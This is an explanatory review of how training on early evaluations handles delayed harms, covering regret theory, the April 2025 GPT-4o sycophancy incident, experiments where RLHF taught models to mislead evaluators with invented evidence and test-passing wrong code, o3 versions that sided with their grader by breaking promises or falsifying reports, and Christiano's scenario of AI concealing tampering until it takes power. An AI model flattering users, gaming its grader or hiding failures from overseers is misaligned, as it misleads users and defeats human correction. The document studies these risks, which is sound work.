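### Conditions that the theorems do not cover

**Neural networks.** Rotation works with any learner that has a guarantee under immediate feedback. If a neural network had such a guarantee, a developer could handle a delay of 365 rounds by training 366 separate networks, each on 1/366 of the data. For a large language model, this would be far too expensive. Methods that use a single learner need a limit on how much its choices drift between results, and theorists usually derive that limit from convexity. *Delayed Feedback in Online Non-Convex Optimization* (2024) proves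 guarantees for certain non-convex losses, including "quasar-convex" ones, for which the slope at any point still leads broadly towards the best choice. Its bounds get worse as the losses become less convex, and a real network's loss is not guaranteed to belong to this class.

**Irreversible losses.** A learner can make a few disastrous mistakes and still have low average regret. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that the usual goal of regret that grows more slowly than T assumes that no mistake is catastrophic. The paper uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error.

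*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a choice called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which without trying one. Some definitions of regret hide the damage because they compare the learner with alternatives only in the situations it reaches. Every action in Hell is equally bad, so by these definitions a learner accumulates no further regret once it is there. Similarly, an adviser that wrongly persuaded a company to abandon a product could score perfectly afterwards by giving advice that suits a company without it.

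In both papers, the learner can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the same situation. The 2024 paper proves that, in general, a learner that doesn't ask constantly is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The learner can do better if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and actions that are safe in one situation are usually safe in similar ones. It then asks less and less often over time and becomes almost as safe as the mentor. The 2025 paper extends this result to earning high rewards as well as avoiding catastrophe.

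This is an advance for a surgical robot, since an experienced surgeon can often see which cut would be fatal. It helps less when outcomes are slow and nobody knows the right answer yet. The mentor has to answer before the learner acts, and the theorem guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the mentor. If the mentor would also have dropped the product, the learner can drop it and ruin the business while the guarantee still holds.

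A bank that keeps rejecting loan applications from one group may make that group poorer and less able to repay future loans. In *Bandit Learning with Delayed Impact of Actions*, Tang, Ho and Liu (2020) study learners whose past choices affect later rewards in this way. They show that standard bandit algorithms that ignore this effect have regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Their own algorithm keeps each policy fixed long enough for the influence of earlier policies to fade before it evaluates the current one. With K actions, its regret is of order KT^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on this dependence on T and K.

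With ten groups and 3,650 daily rounds, the bound is about 2,370, even if the bank sees every repayment immediately. Tang and colleagues note that when rewards take longer to assess, each round has to be longer too. If each round lasted a year, ten years would contain only ten rounds, and the bound would exceed the most the bank could lose. Their main result also requires the influence of past actions to fade, so it does not cover a decision that permanently closes off an option.

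A more detailed model lets each action move the learner from one situation to another. Van der Hoeven and colleagues found that delay still adds a loss of order √D in this model, but only if the learner already knows how its actions change the situation. Their learner also starts afresh in each episode. An economic adviser doesn't already know how advice will change the economy and can't start afresh.

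**Feedback can be wrong as well as late.** *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) studies learners that train on comparisons between two options, the kind of feedback developers often collect from people to train language models. Some comparisons arrive late, and an opponent can reverse up to C of them. For a problem with m features, regret is of order m(√T + C + √D), again up to logarithmic factors.

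The bound takes the square root of the delay, but not of C, the number of wrong comparisons. If 5% of comparisons are wrong, C is 0.05T, and the average regret may never fall to zero however long the system runs. Oh warns that delay also makes errors more harmful, because each comparison has more influence when few have arrived, but the bound just adds the effects of delay and errors.

Bar-On and Mansour reach a similar result for errors that remain after all the feedback has arrived. If the observed loss of an action can permanently differ from its true loss by up to ε, the bound includes a term proportional to εT. If the observations are unrelated to the true losses, no method can guarantee low regret.

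These results give a developer a reason to use quick, imperfect scores. Suppose the fund adviser trained on immediate scores that were never wrong by more than 0.1. Ignoring constants, its average regret over ten years would be at most about 0.13, compared with 0.48 if it waited a year for the true results. The true results would give the better guarantee only after about 207 years. But this comparison holds only if the scores are nearly right for every action the adviser might take. Someone could check that for ten funds, but a language model can write endless different recommendations, and training on the scores will favour any that the evaluator overrates.

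## Training on early approval can reward work that only looks good

An evaluator who scores advice on the day an AI system gives it avoids the long wait for results. But the score leaves out any cost that appears only after the evaluation. If postponing a cost raises the score, retraining on such scores makes the system postpone costs more often.

### How training spreads a postponed cost

Suppose an AI system schedules maintenance for a chain of factories, and its developer scores each decision by the factory's profit at the end of the month. Postponing a repair saves $1,000 this month but causes $3,000 of breakdowns nine months later. The company loses $2,000, but the developer sees a $1,000 gain and trains the system to do it again. Nobody has to intend this, because training makes high-scoring decisions more likely whatever the reason for the score.

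Suppose the system at first postpones 10% of these repairs. Postponing earns an average score of 0.6, repairing at once earns 0.5, and each round of retraining changes the probability of a decision in proportion to its score. The odds of postponing then rise by a fifth every round. With weekly retraining, the system postpones 81% of the repairs after 20 weeks and 99% by day 270, when the first breakdowns occur. Frequent retraining normally helps a developer correct errors sooner, but here it makes the error more common before anyone has seen the breakdowns it causes.

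Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how reinforcement learning changes a model's traits and arrive at the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in average trait = Cov(score, trait) / average score

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the trait and the score rise and fall together. In the factory example it is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.009. Dividing that by the average score, 0.51, shows that the share of postponed repairs rises by 1.8 percentage points in the first round. Soubki and colleagues trained language models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and found that their version of the equation closely tracked the changes they measured.

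Training can spread a trait that does not itself raise the score but tends to accompany something that does. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. For example, if evaluators prefer confident advice, and confident advice tends to leave out long-term risks, training will make the system leave out those risks more often, even if no evaluator wanted that.

### Whether the model aims at the score

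Training on early approval can miss some delayed harms without encouraging them. For example, an AI adviser might sometimes recommend a supplier whose parts fail after two years. If evaluators like that supplier no more than the others, and recommending it isn't correlated with anything else they like, training on their approval leaves the mistake about as common as before. The developer can still correct it by retraining on late results, though slowly.

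The factory system has a different problem, because training rewards its mistake. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. The system may just have picked up the habit of leaving repairs for later, without knowing that anyone is scoring it.

A more capable model might work out that its developer calculates profit on the last day of the month, and schedule its costs for the day after. Researchers call this reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, stresses that reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. In a well-known case of reward hacking, a boat in a racing game circled, hitting the same targets for points, with no concept of reward. Conversely, a reward-seeking model that could fake its test results might behave as intended only because it expects the evaluator to notice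 the faking.

If the developer starts counting breakdowns in the score, further training should gradually remove the factory system's habit. A reward-seeking model that learned of the change could adapt immediately, and would then have a reason to look for harms that the new score still left out.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

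OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the incident cannot show how much the ratings contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good. So did its A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because users seemed to like it. The A/B tests could not independently check the thumbs-up signal, since both depended largely on how people reacted at the time.

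OpenAI's first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company said it had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. On Monday, three days after completing the release, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

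OpenAI could move this quickly because flattery is visible in the text of an answer, so it did not have to wait to see how the impulsive decisions turned out. Suppose the update had instead made the model slightly more likely to recommend career changes that sound exciting but that people regret a year later. The thumbs-up data and the A/B tests could have looked just as good, and nobody would have noticed a problem by Sunday. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch, so at that pace the regrets would have begun about five updates later.

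### Better at persuading than at the task

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of selection in a controlled experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on human judgements of its answers, usually through a second model trained to imitate those judgements. The experiment used models with about seven billion weights each, which are small and old by today's standards.

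Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They trained it in two ways, once on judgements of similar arguments and once on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They trained a different model to write programs, rewarding it if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. In a pilot study, human evaluators had relied on a few simple tests of this kind.

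Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether an answer came from before or after the training.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
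|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the models' answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The reading model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the tests evaluators came up with. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easy to find.

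The evaluators did not put in less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct. Those models improved at the task and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which is good evidence that the flawed training signal caused the problem.

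The evaluators in this experiment could have found the truth if they had had more time. But an evaluator who judges a slow business decision before customers have reacted must go by appearances, however long they study it. That makes the result more worrying for slow decisions, though the experiment did not test any. The experiment also does not show that the models had any idea of an evaluator, because training that reinforced whatever earned reward could have produced the same behaviour.

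### Siding with the grader

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model acts just like a well-intentioned one whenever the score rewards what its developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The first copy should be more honest if the model follows its developers, and the second if it follows its grader.

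The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The version saved late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A test that gave the models a reason to falsify reports to a regulator produced a similar pattern.

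Højmark and colleagues also used choices with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 more often followed the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the results changed little during training. The models were therefore becoming more responsive to the grader specifically, not to authority in general. The trend was strong on some evaluations and weak or mixed on others.

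The o3 result may not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it does not overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning makes models seek reward.

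Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Variety may be one such pressure, since a simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training is more varied. The habit of postponing repairs is rewarded only in maintenance tasks, so if a developer divides the same amount of training among 100 kinds of task, that habit gets about a hundredth of the reinforcement, while working out what the grader checks can be rewarded in all 100. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start.

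Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training would favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. For decisions whose results take a long time to appear, the danger is that a model guided by its grader has no reason to avoid harm that appears after grading. The o3 experiments did not include such delayed harm, so they are only indirect evidence of how a model would treat it.

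### What a model learns from a late penalty

When a delayed harm appears, a developer can give the decision that caused it a bad score and retrain the model. Christiano argued in an online discussion that this can teach the model either of two lessons.

Christiano's example was an AI system that writes software for a business. The developer could judge the code by reading it and asking for an explanation, or could run it and see what users say in the first hour. Christiano thought running the code was often much more informative, especially when the system writes better code than its evaluators can. But training on those results also rewards code that hides problems, tampers with logs or fakes user reports. MONA, a training method that scores each step by an overseer's judgement instead of its later results, tries to remove this incentive. Christiano gave a 40% chance, which he called a wild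 guess, that such tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the techniques of the time.

The developer might discover the tampering much later, perhaps by contacting users directly or noticing that customers had not come back. If it then penalises those cases, the model may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that the developer would catch by that later date. Both behaviours would get the same score in training. Christiano compared the second to overfitting, in which a model learns the details of its training examples instead of the general rule.

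If a system learned to conceal its failures for longer, the developer would be worse off, because a system meant only for short tasks would now have a reason to plan months ahead. This could happen even if the developer never trained on the late failures. Christiano imagined that 5% of AI systems have long-term goals and 95% have short-term ones. The 95% keep taking quick opportunities to tamper and getting caught, so developers end up choosing the 5%. If developers keep removing every failure they can find and correct, only the failures they can't correct will remain. In his worst case, AI systems have by then permanently taken power away from people.

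One participant in the discussion doubted that it would get that far. Hiding almost every trace of tampering would be hard even for a very capable system, so people would notice some failures and become alarmed. Companies would also have good reason to respond, because much of the harm would fall on them. The participant thought using a misaligned AI was more like employing a dishonest accountant than emitting carbon dioxide, which mostly harms other people.

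Another participant replied that companies would train against the visible failures, making them rarer. Regulators might even require the same training everywhere, and people would attribute the remaining failures to flaws in the technique that could still be fixed. The participant compared this to the overuse of antibiotics, which solves each immediate problem but makes a later one worse.

Christiano accepted that tampering would almost certainly hurt a company's profits. But he thought fine-tuning could quickly fix any problem common enough to hurt profits, so companies would be tempted to use it. He also thought things had a good chance of turning out well, particularly if someone found an easy technical solution.

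The point about who bears the cost is strongest when losses are large, quick and easy to trace. A company that loses $500 on each of thousands of recommendations may never connect the losses to its adviser. Even if it does, it wants the losses to stop, and they would appear to stop whether the adviser became honest or got better at hiding them.

### How to tell honesty from concealment

A developer could set aside a random sample of decisions, check them long after the usual date and never train on the results. Suppose it penalises failures discovered within 90 days and checks the sample after a year. Before the penalty, 4% of decisions fail within 90 days and another 2% fail later in the year.

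- If the figures fall to 1% and 0.5%, the model has probably learned something general about avoiding failure.
- If they change to 1% and 5%, training has moved failures past the checking date.
- If they change to 1% and 2%, the result is ambiguous, because the later failures may be honest mistakes that 90 days of data could not teach the model to avoid.

This check takes a year and misses anything that stays hidden longer. A developer could get a faster answer by adapting the method of Højmark and colleagues: teach one copy of the model that checks stop after 90 days and another that they continue for ten years, then give both the same opportunities to hide a drawback. The two copies should behave the same way if the model is honest, but if it has learned to conceal drawbacks, the copy taught that checks stop after 90 days should hide more.

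Some evidence suggests that penalties can teach a model the wrong lesson. Højmark and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which training against misbehaviour carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. They suggest that such training may only change a model's beliefs about what earns a reward in particular settings. However, models sometimes recognise these experiments as tests. In one transcript, a model took a statement of the grader's preference to be a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership instead.

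Developers can also look for signs of concealment in a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. The method did little better than chance on their own models, which had learned through ordinary training to mislead people. Højmark and colleagues cite more recent and more encouraging work by Anthropic researchers, who found an internal representation of the grader in the company's Claude Fable 5 model. When the researchers suppressed it, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. To trust such a method for decisions with slow feedback, a developer would have to test it on harms that a model had hidden during ordinary training, and it may take a year or more to find any.

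## Measured gaps between early evaluation and later results

Early evaluations can be wrong simply because the evaluators lack information, even when nobody has trained an AI system to score well on them. A reviewer reading a research proposal does not know how the experiments will turn out, and a programmer who sees new code pass its tests does not know how hard the next change will be. Some researchers have compared early evaluations of AI work with later results in research, software and education. None of them trained a model on the early evaluations, though the models' earlier training on human approval may have contributed to the gaps.

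A gap matters most for training if it changes which work looks best. If evaluators overrate everything by the same amount, training on their scores still favours the right decisions.

### Research ideas

In an earlier study, Chenglei Si and his colleagues at Stanford asked experts to rate research ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. Ideas from the AI system, which was built on the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got higher average scores than human ideas for novelty, excitement and expected effectiveness. All the ideas were about new ways of prompting language models, and were meant to take no more than three months to test.

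In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers each carry out one of those ideas. Of the 43 ideas, 24 came from the AI system and 19 from human experts. The researchers each chose a topic, received a random idea on it, and spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 expert reviewers scored the papers and code from 1 to 10, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

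| Measure | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.0 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.8 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.8 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.3 |

The AI ideas started significantly ahead of the human ideas on all four measures, then fell significantly further on all four. They finished with lower averages, but none of the final differences is statistically significant if each idea counts once. If each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the human ideas are significantly ahead on everything except novelty, but four or five reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general. The study is good evidence that the AI ideas lost their early lead, but not that they were worse than the human ideas.

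The early scores were also a poor guide to which ideas would succeed. Si and colleagues found that ideas' early and later scores were only weakly correlated in most cases. For excitement about the AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, so training on the early scores might have made the system's ideas worse. The average effectiveness score of the AI ideas fell by about a fifth of the scale, whereas the fund adviser's quick scores were never wrong by more than a tenth of it.

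Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was "pretty hard to predict". Almost all the reviewers who saw results took them into account. They also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods, heavy computing requirements and unusual choices of metric, which reviewers of the proposals had mostly overlooked.

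Some AI-written proposals also called for more work than anyone could do in the time available. One planned to have native speakers of several languages judge a model's answers, which excited reviewers. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer counted this as a weakness. Six AI ideas had a human evaluation replaced in this way, and no human ideas did, but leaving them out did not change the main result.

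*IdeaScientist* (2026) points out that a poor result can depend on the skill of the person who tested the idea as well as the quality of the idea. The researchers who tested AI ideas spent less time on them, 94 hours on average compared with 113. But reviewers rated the two groups' code equally and thought both had followed the ideas about equally closely, so poor execution probably explains little of the gap.

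The way the AI ideas were chosen may explain more. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the AI system started from 4,000 seed ideas per topic and ranked them in a tournament. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes that each human expert contributed only one idea. The idea that looks best among many usually looks better than it is. If an idea's apparent quality is its true quality plus a random error that varies just as much, then on average half of the best-looking idea's lead over the others is error. Human reviewers would have corrected this if their mistakes were unrelated to the ranking system's, but both judged only the written proposals, so they probably made some of the same mistakes.

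In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each carried out 50 of their own ideas. Many of the ideas ran successfully, and each model's best one beat the existing solution. But these results reveal little about whether anyone could have picked out the best ideas beforehand. Training on the measured results can also make a model's ideas less varied, according to *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026).

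In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 ideas from three models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. They found that the best of five current models could predict only about half of the variation in the results.

In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers compared proposals from AI agents with papers from 2026, without knowing which was which. Four of the six models behind the agents were from the same year. The reviewers scored the AI proposals lower on most measures, even before anyone had carried them out. The papers were ideas that people had already selected and developed, so this result does not contradict the early lead that Si and colleagues found. None of these studies repeats the comparison of human and AI ideas before and after execution, so it is unclear whether newer models have closed the gap.

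### Code after it joins a project

Programmers usually add new code to a project once it passes its tests and a reviewer approves it. Its value also depends on how easy it is to change later. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, measured this with pairs of tasks. They deleted working functions from real software projects and had an AI agent rewrite them. Then they had an agent complete a second task, such as fixing a bug, starting from either the agent's code or the original human code. Both versions had passed the same tests after the first task, so an evaluator relying on those tests would have rated them equally.

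The two versions could be compared for all four models on 406 tasks. GPT-5 completed as many second tasks on agent code as on human code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5 each completed 25 fewer on agent code, a drop of 6 percentage points, and GLM 4.7 completed 39 fewer, a drop of almost 10. The largest drop on any benchmark was GLM 4.7's, from 45.2% to 32.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks from professional software. On the two smallest benchmarks, no difference was larger than two tasks. Each model attempted each task only once per version, so some of the differences are due to chance. When a model succeeded on only one version of a task, it was the version with agent code about a third of the time.

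Patel and colleagues tried to explain the cases where only one version succeeded. Differences between the agent's original code and the human code on standard quality measures, such as length and the number of possible paths through a function, did not explain them. Differences in how the code handled errors or invalid input were more informative. For example, the agent's code might return an empty value where the human code would have raised an error. When the agent had made such a change, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 83% higher. But all the measures together explained little, and an AI judge could trace the failed test to such a change in only about a fifth of the cases it examined. The tests for the second task came from the projects' own histories, so they may favour code that behaves like the original in ways that the first task did not specify.

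Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, studied technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later work harder, in real projects over a longer period. They examined about 302,600 commits, or saved changes, that carried an AI assistant's name. They ran static analysis, which checks code for faults without running it, before and after each commit. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, for a total of 484,366. Nine in ten of these problems were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but usually do not stop it working.

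Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the problems they could follow were still in the latest version of the project. The share was similar for problems less than three months old (21.3%) and those more than nine months old (22.8%). Developers may therefore fix most problems quickly and leave the rest indefinitely, but this evidence is indirect because the older and newer problems come from different commits.

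The same AI assistants also cleaned up existing code. Their commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 compared with 432,748), but added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. Programmers often use AI without leaving a record of it, so Liu and colleagues had no human comparison group and could not determine whether AI creates more technical debt than people do. They checked a sample of the reported problems by hand and found that about 14% were false alarms.

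*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared 518 open-source projects, before and after they began accepting code from AI agents, with similar projects. In projects with no sign of earlier AI use, commits more than doubled in the first month and averaged 36% above the expected level over the whole period. In projects whose developers already used AI-assisted editors, commits rose for a few months but were about 35% below the expected level by the sixth month. Someone who judged the agents on their first month would have been much too optimistic about this second group.

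Overall, static-analysis warnings rose by about 18% and code complexity by about 39%. But in the projects that already used AI-assisted editors, complexity was unusually high two months before they adopted the agents, so the agents may not have caused all of the increase.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), a randomised experiment, found no evidence that AI assistance made code harder for others to extend. It recruited 151 participants, almost all professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others then extended that code without AI, and neither their speed nor the quality of their code differed significantly according to whether the first developer had used AI. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of open-source projects. But the experiment took place in late 2024, before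 autonomous coding agents were common, and the assistants it tested left much more of the work to the programmer than those agents do.

In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared 508 files written by agents with 508 written by people. The agents' files received about half as many changes in their first month, and bug fixes made up 12% of all later changes to them, compared with 17% for the files written by people. The agents' code may have had fewer faults, but Sawada and colleagues warn that developers may instead have avoided code they found hard to understand, or that some of the files were hardly used.

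Some of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. Warnings and complexity are easy to count, but it is not clear how well they predict later costs. Borg and colleagues cite earlier research that linked their own code-quality score to defects and maintenance costs. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, however, complexity in the agent's code did not help predict whether the next task would fail. A 39% increase in complexity is a reason to look for higher maintenance costs, but none of these studies measured what the increase cost the projects.

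### School mathematics

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested AI tutors on nearly 1,000 high school students. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the four 90-minute sessions, held at a school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam on very similar problems without books or computers.

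The trial randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only their books and notes. A second group could also use GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had books, notes and GPT Tutor, which was the same model instructed to give hints but never the full solution. Teachers had supplied GPT Tutor with the correct answers and a list of common mistakes.

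| Help during practice | Practice marks | Exam marks |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% but lowered exam marks by 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 30% for the reduction. GPT Tutor raised practice marks by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam marks. An evaluator who saw only the practice marks would have been right to prefer GPT Tutor to GPT Base, but wrong to think that either helped students learn more than books did.

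GPT Base was right only about half the time when asked for an answer, but its mistakes do not seem to explain the lower exam marks. If students had learned faulty methods from it, they should have done worst on exam problems that matched the ones it reasoned about incorrectly. Bastani and colleagues found no evidence of this. Most students who used GPT Base simply asked it for answers, so they probably missed the practice they needed.

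Students who used GPT Base did not realize they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they had not. Even high-achieving students were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A developer that asked these students to rate the tutors would have received misleading approval, as OpenAI did from users of its flattering model.

The trial took place at one school and used a 2023 model, and students took the exam minutes after the practice, so it cannot show whether the harm lasted. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, also found that people did worse on their own after AI help. However, trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had mixed results.

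### Would a quick check have been enough?

These delays were all short compared with the years a medical discovery or an interest rate decision can take to show its effects. The mathematics exam came within 90 minutes, the second coding task could follow the first immediately, and the research ideas took up to three months. Only the studies of open-source projects followed the effects of AI code for six months or more. Even the final scores for the research ideas were early judgements, because reviewers gave them before other scientists had tried to build on the work.

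The problem in the mathematics trial was the easiest to catch. Practice marks measured what a student and GPT-4 could do together, but the purpose was for the student to learn. A school could check whether students had learned by setting a few similar problems without the AI. It would not need to wait until the end of the year or have an expert read the conversations.

Checks on code are also quick, but they catch different problems. As soon as the AI wrote the code, static analysis could have reported the problems that Liu and colleagues counted, so the information needed to find those that remained months later was available from the start. To find out whether code will be hard to change, a developer could have an agent attempt a likely next change, as Patel and colleagues did, before accepting the code. This takes computing time rather than months, but the developer has to guess what changes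 the project will need.

A more careful reading of the research proposals could have caught some of the missing comparisons and unaffordable human evaluations, but it could not have shown whether the methods worked. A small pilot experiment might have ruled out the worst ideas in much less than 100 hours. AI agents can make such pilots cheaper when a computer can run the whole experiment, but not when a medical trial has to follow patients for five years.

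The exam, the second coding task and the pilot all create, early on, the situation in which a hidden drawback would appear. A company considering dropping a product line can test the decision in one region first, but it still has to wait to see whether the customers there come back next year.

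## Whether AI agents notice and act on delayed consequences

An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, may still be working for the company when customers start to leave. If it keeps notes and can read the company's records, it could correct itself before anyone retrains it.

For this kind of correction, the agent must notice an effect, attribute it to its own earlier action, and change course while that still helps. A buyer for a food wholesaler might notice that a restaurant is ordering less, realise that this began after two incomplete deliveries, and make sure the next ones are complete before the restaurant stops ordering altogether.

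The agent still has to wait for the outcome, so it saves only the time people would need to diagnose the problem, then retrain and redeploy the model. For the business adviser with the $500 flaw, saving that time would have prevented only a tenth of the loss. An agent could save more by acting on early signs, such as a few customers ordering less before the accounts show a loss. Its notes can also remain after the model is replaced, so the new model can read what the old one did and why.

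### A simulated wholesaler

Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) tested these steps in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, using SMB Bench, a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler. They work at Oro AI, a company that builds agents, so they have a commercial interest in showing that current agents fall short and that training helps. They published the records of the runs, which lets others check their findings.

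For 90 simulated days, the agent buys the 18 to 20 perishable products that the business sells to walk-in shoppers and six regular customers, such as restaurants and caterers. Each morning it starts a new conversation and remembers only what it has written in its notes. It can search the business's records, compare suppliers' prices and place orders. It can also turn on protection for a regular customer, so that if stock runs short, the simulator buys the missing goods locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

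A regular customer who receives incomplete deliveries orders less in the following weeks. After three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short, that customer's orders fall by two-thirds. Lost sales to walk-in shoppers are hard to see for a different reason, because the records show only what people bought. If a store sells 9 kg of a product on a day when the shelf is empty for half the opening hours, shoppers probably wanted about 18 kg.

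Each of six businesses has three versions. In the normal version, short deliveries do not affect later orders. In the customer-loss and supplier-shock versions they do, and in the supplier-shock version the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. The agent sees identical information on the first day of all three versions, so if it consistently protects customers more in the customer-loss version than in the normal one, it must have learned to do so from later events.

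The score is the change in the value of the business over the 90 days. It includes a deduction for regular customers who have cut their orders, so an agent cannot raise it by neglecting them near the end.

### Three models out of 16 beat a fixed rule

Each of 16 models attempted all 18 tasks three times, which produced 859 scored runs. For comparison, Bansal and colleagues ran a fixed buying rule that orders enough to meet expected demand until the next delivery, plus an extra day and a half of stock. The table gives average profit per quarter for the rule and some of the models.

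| Buyer | All tasks | Normal | Customer loss or supplier shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |
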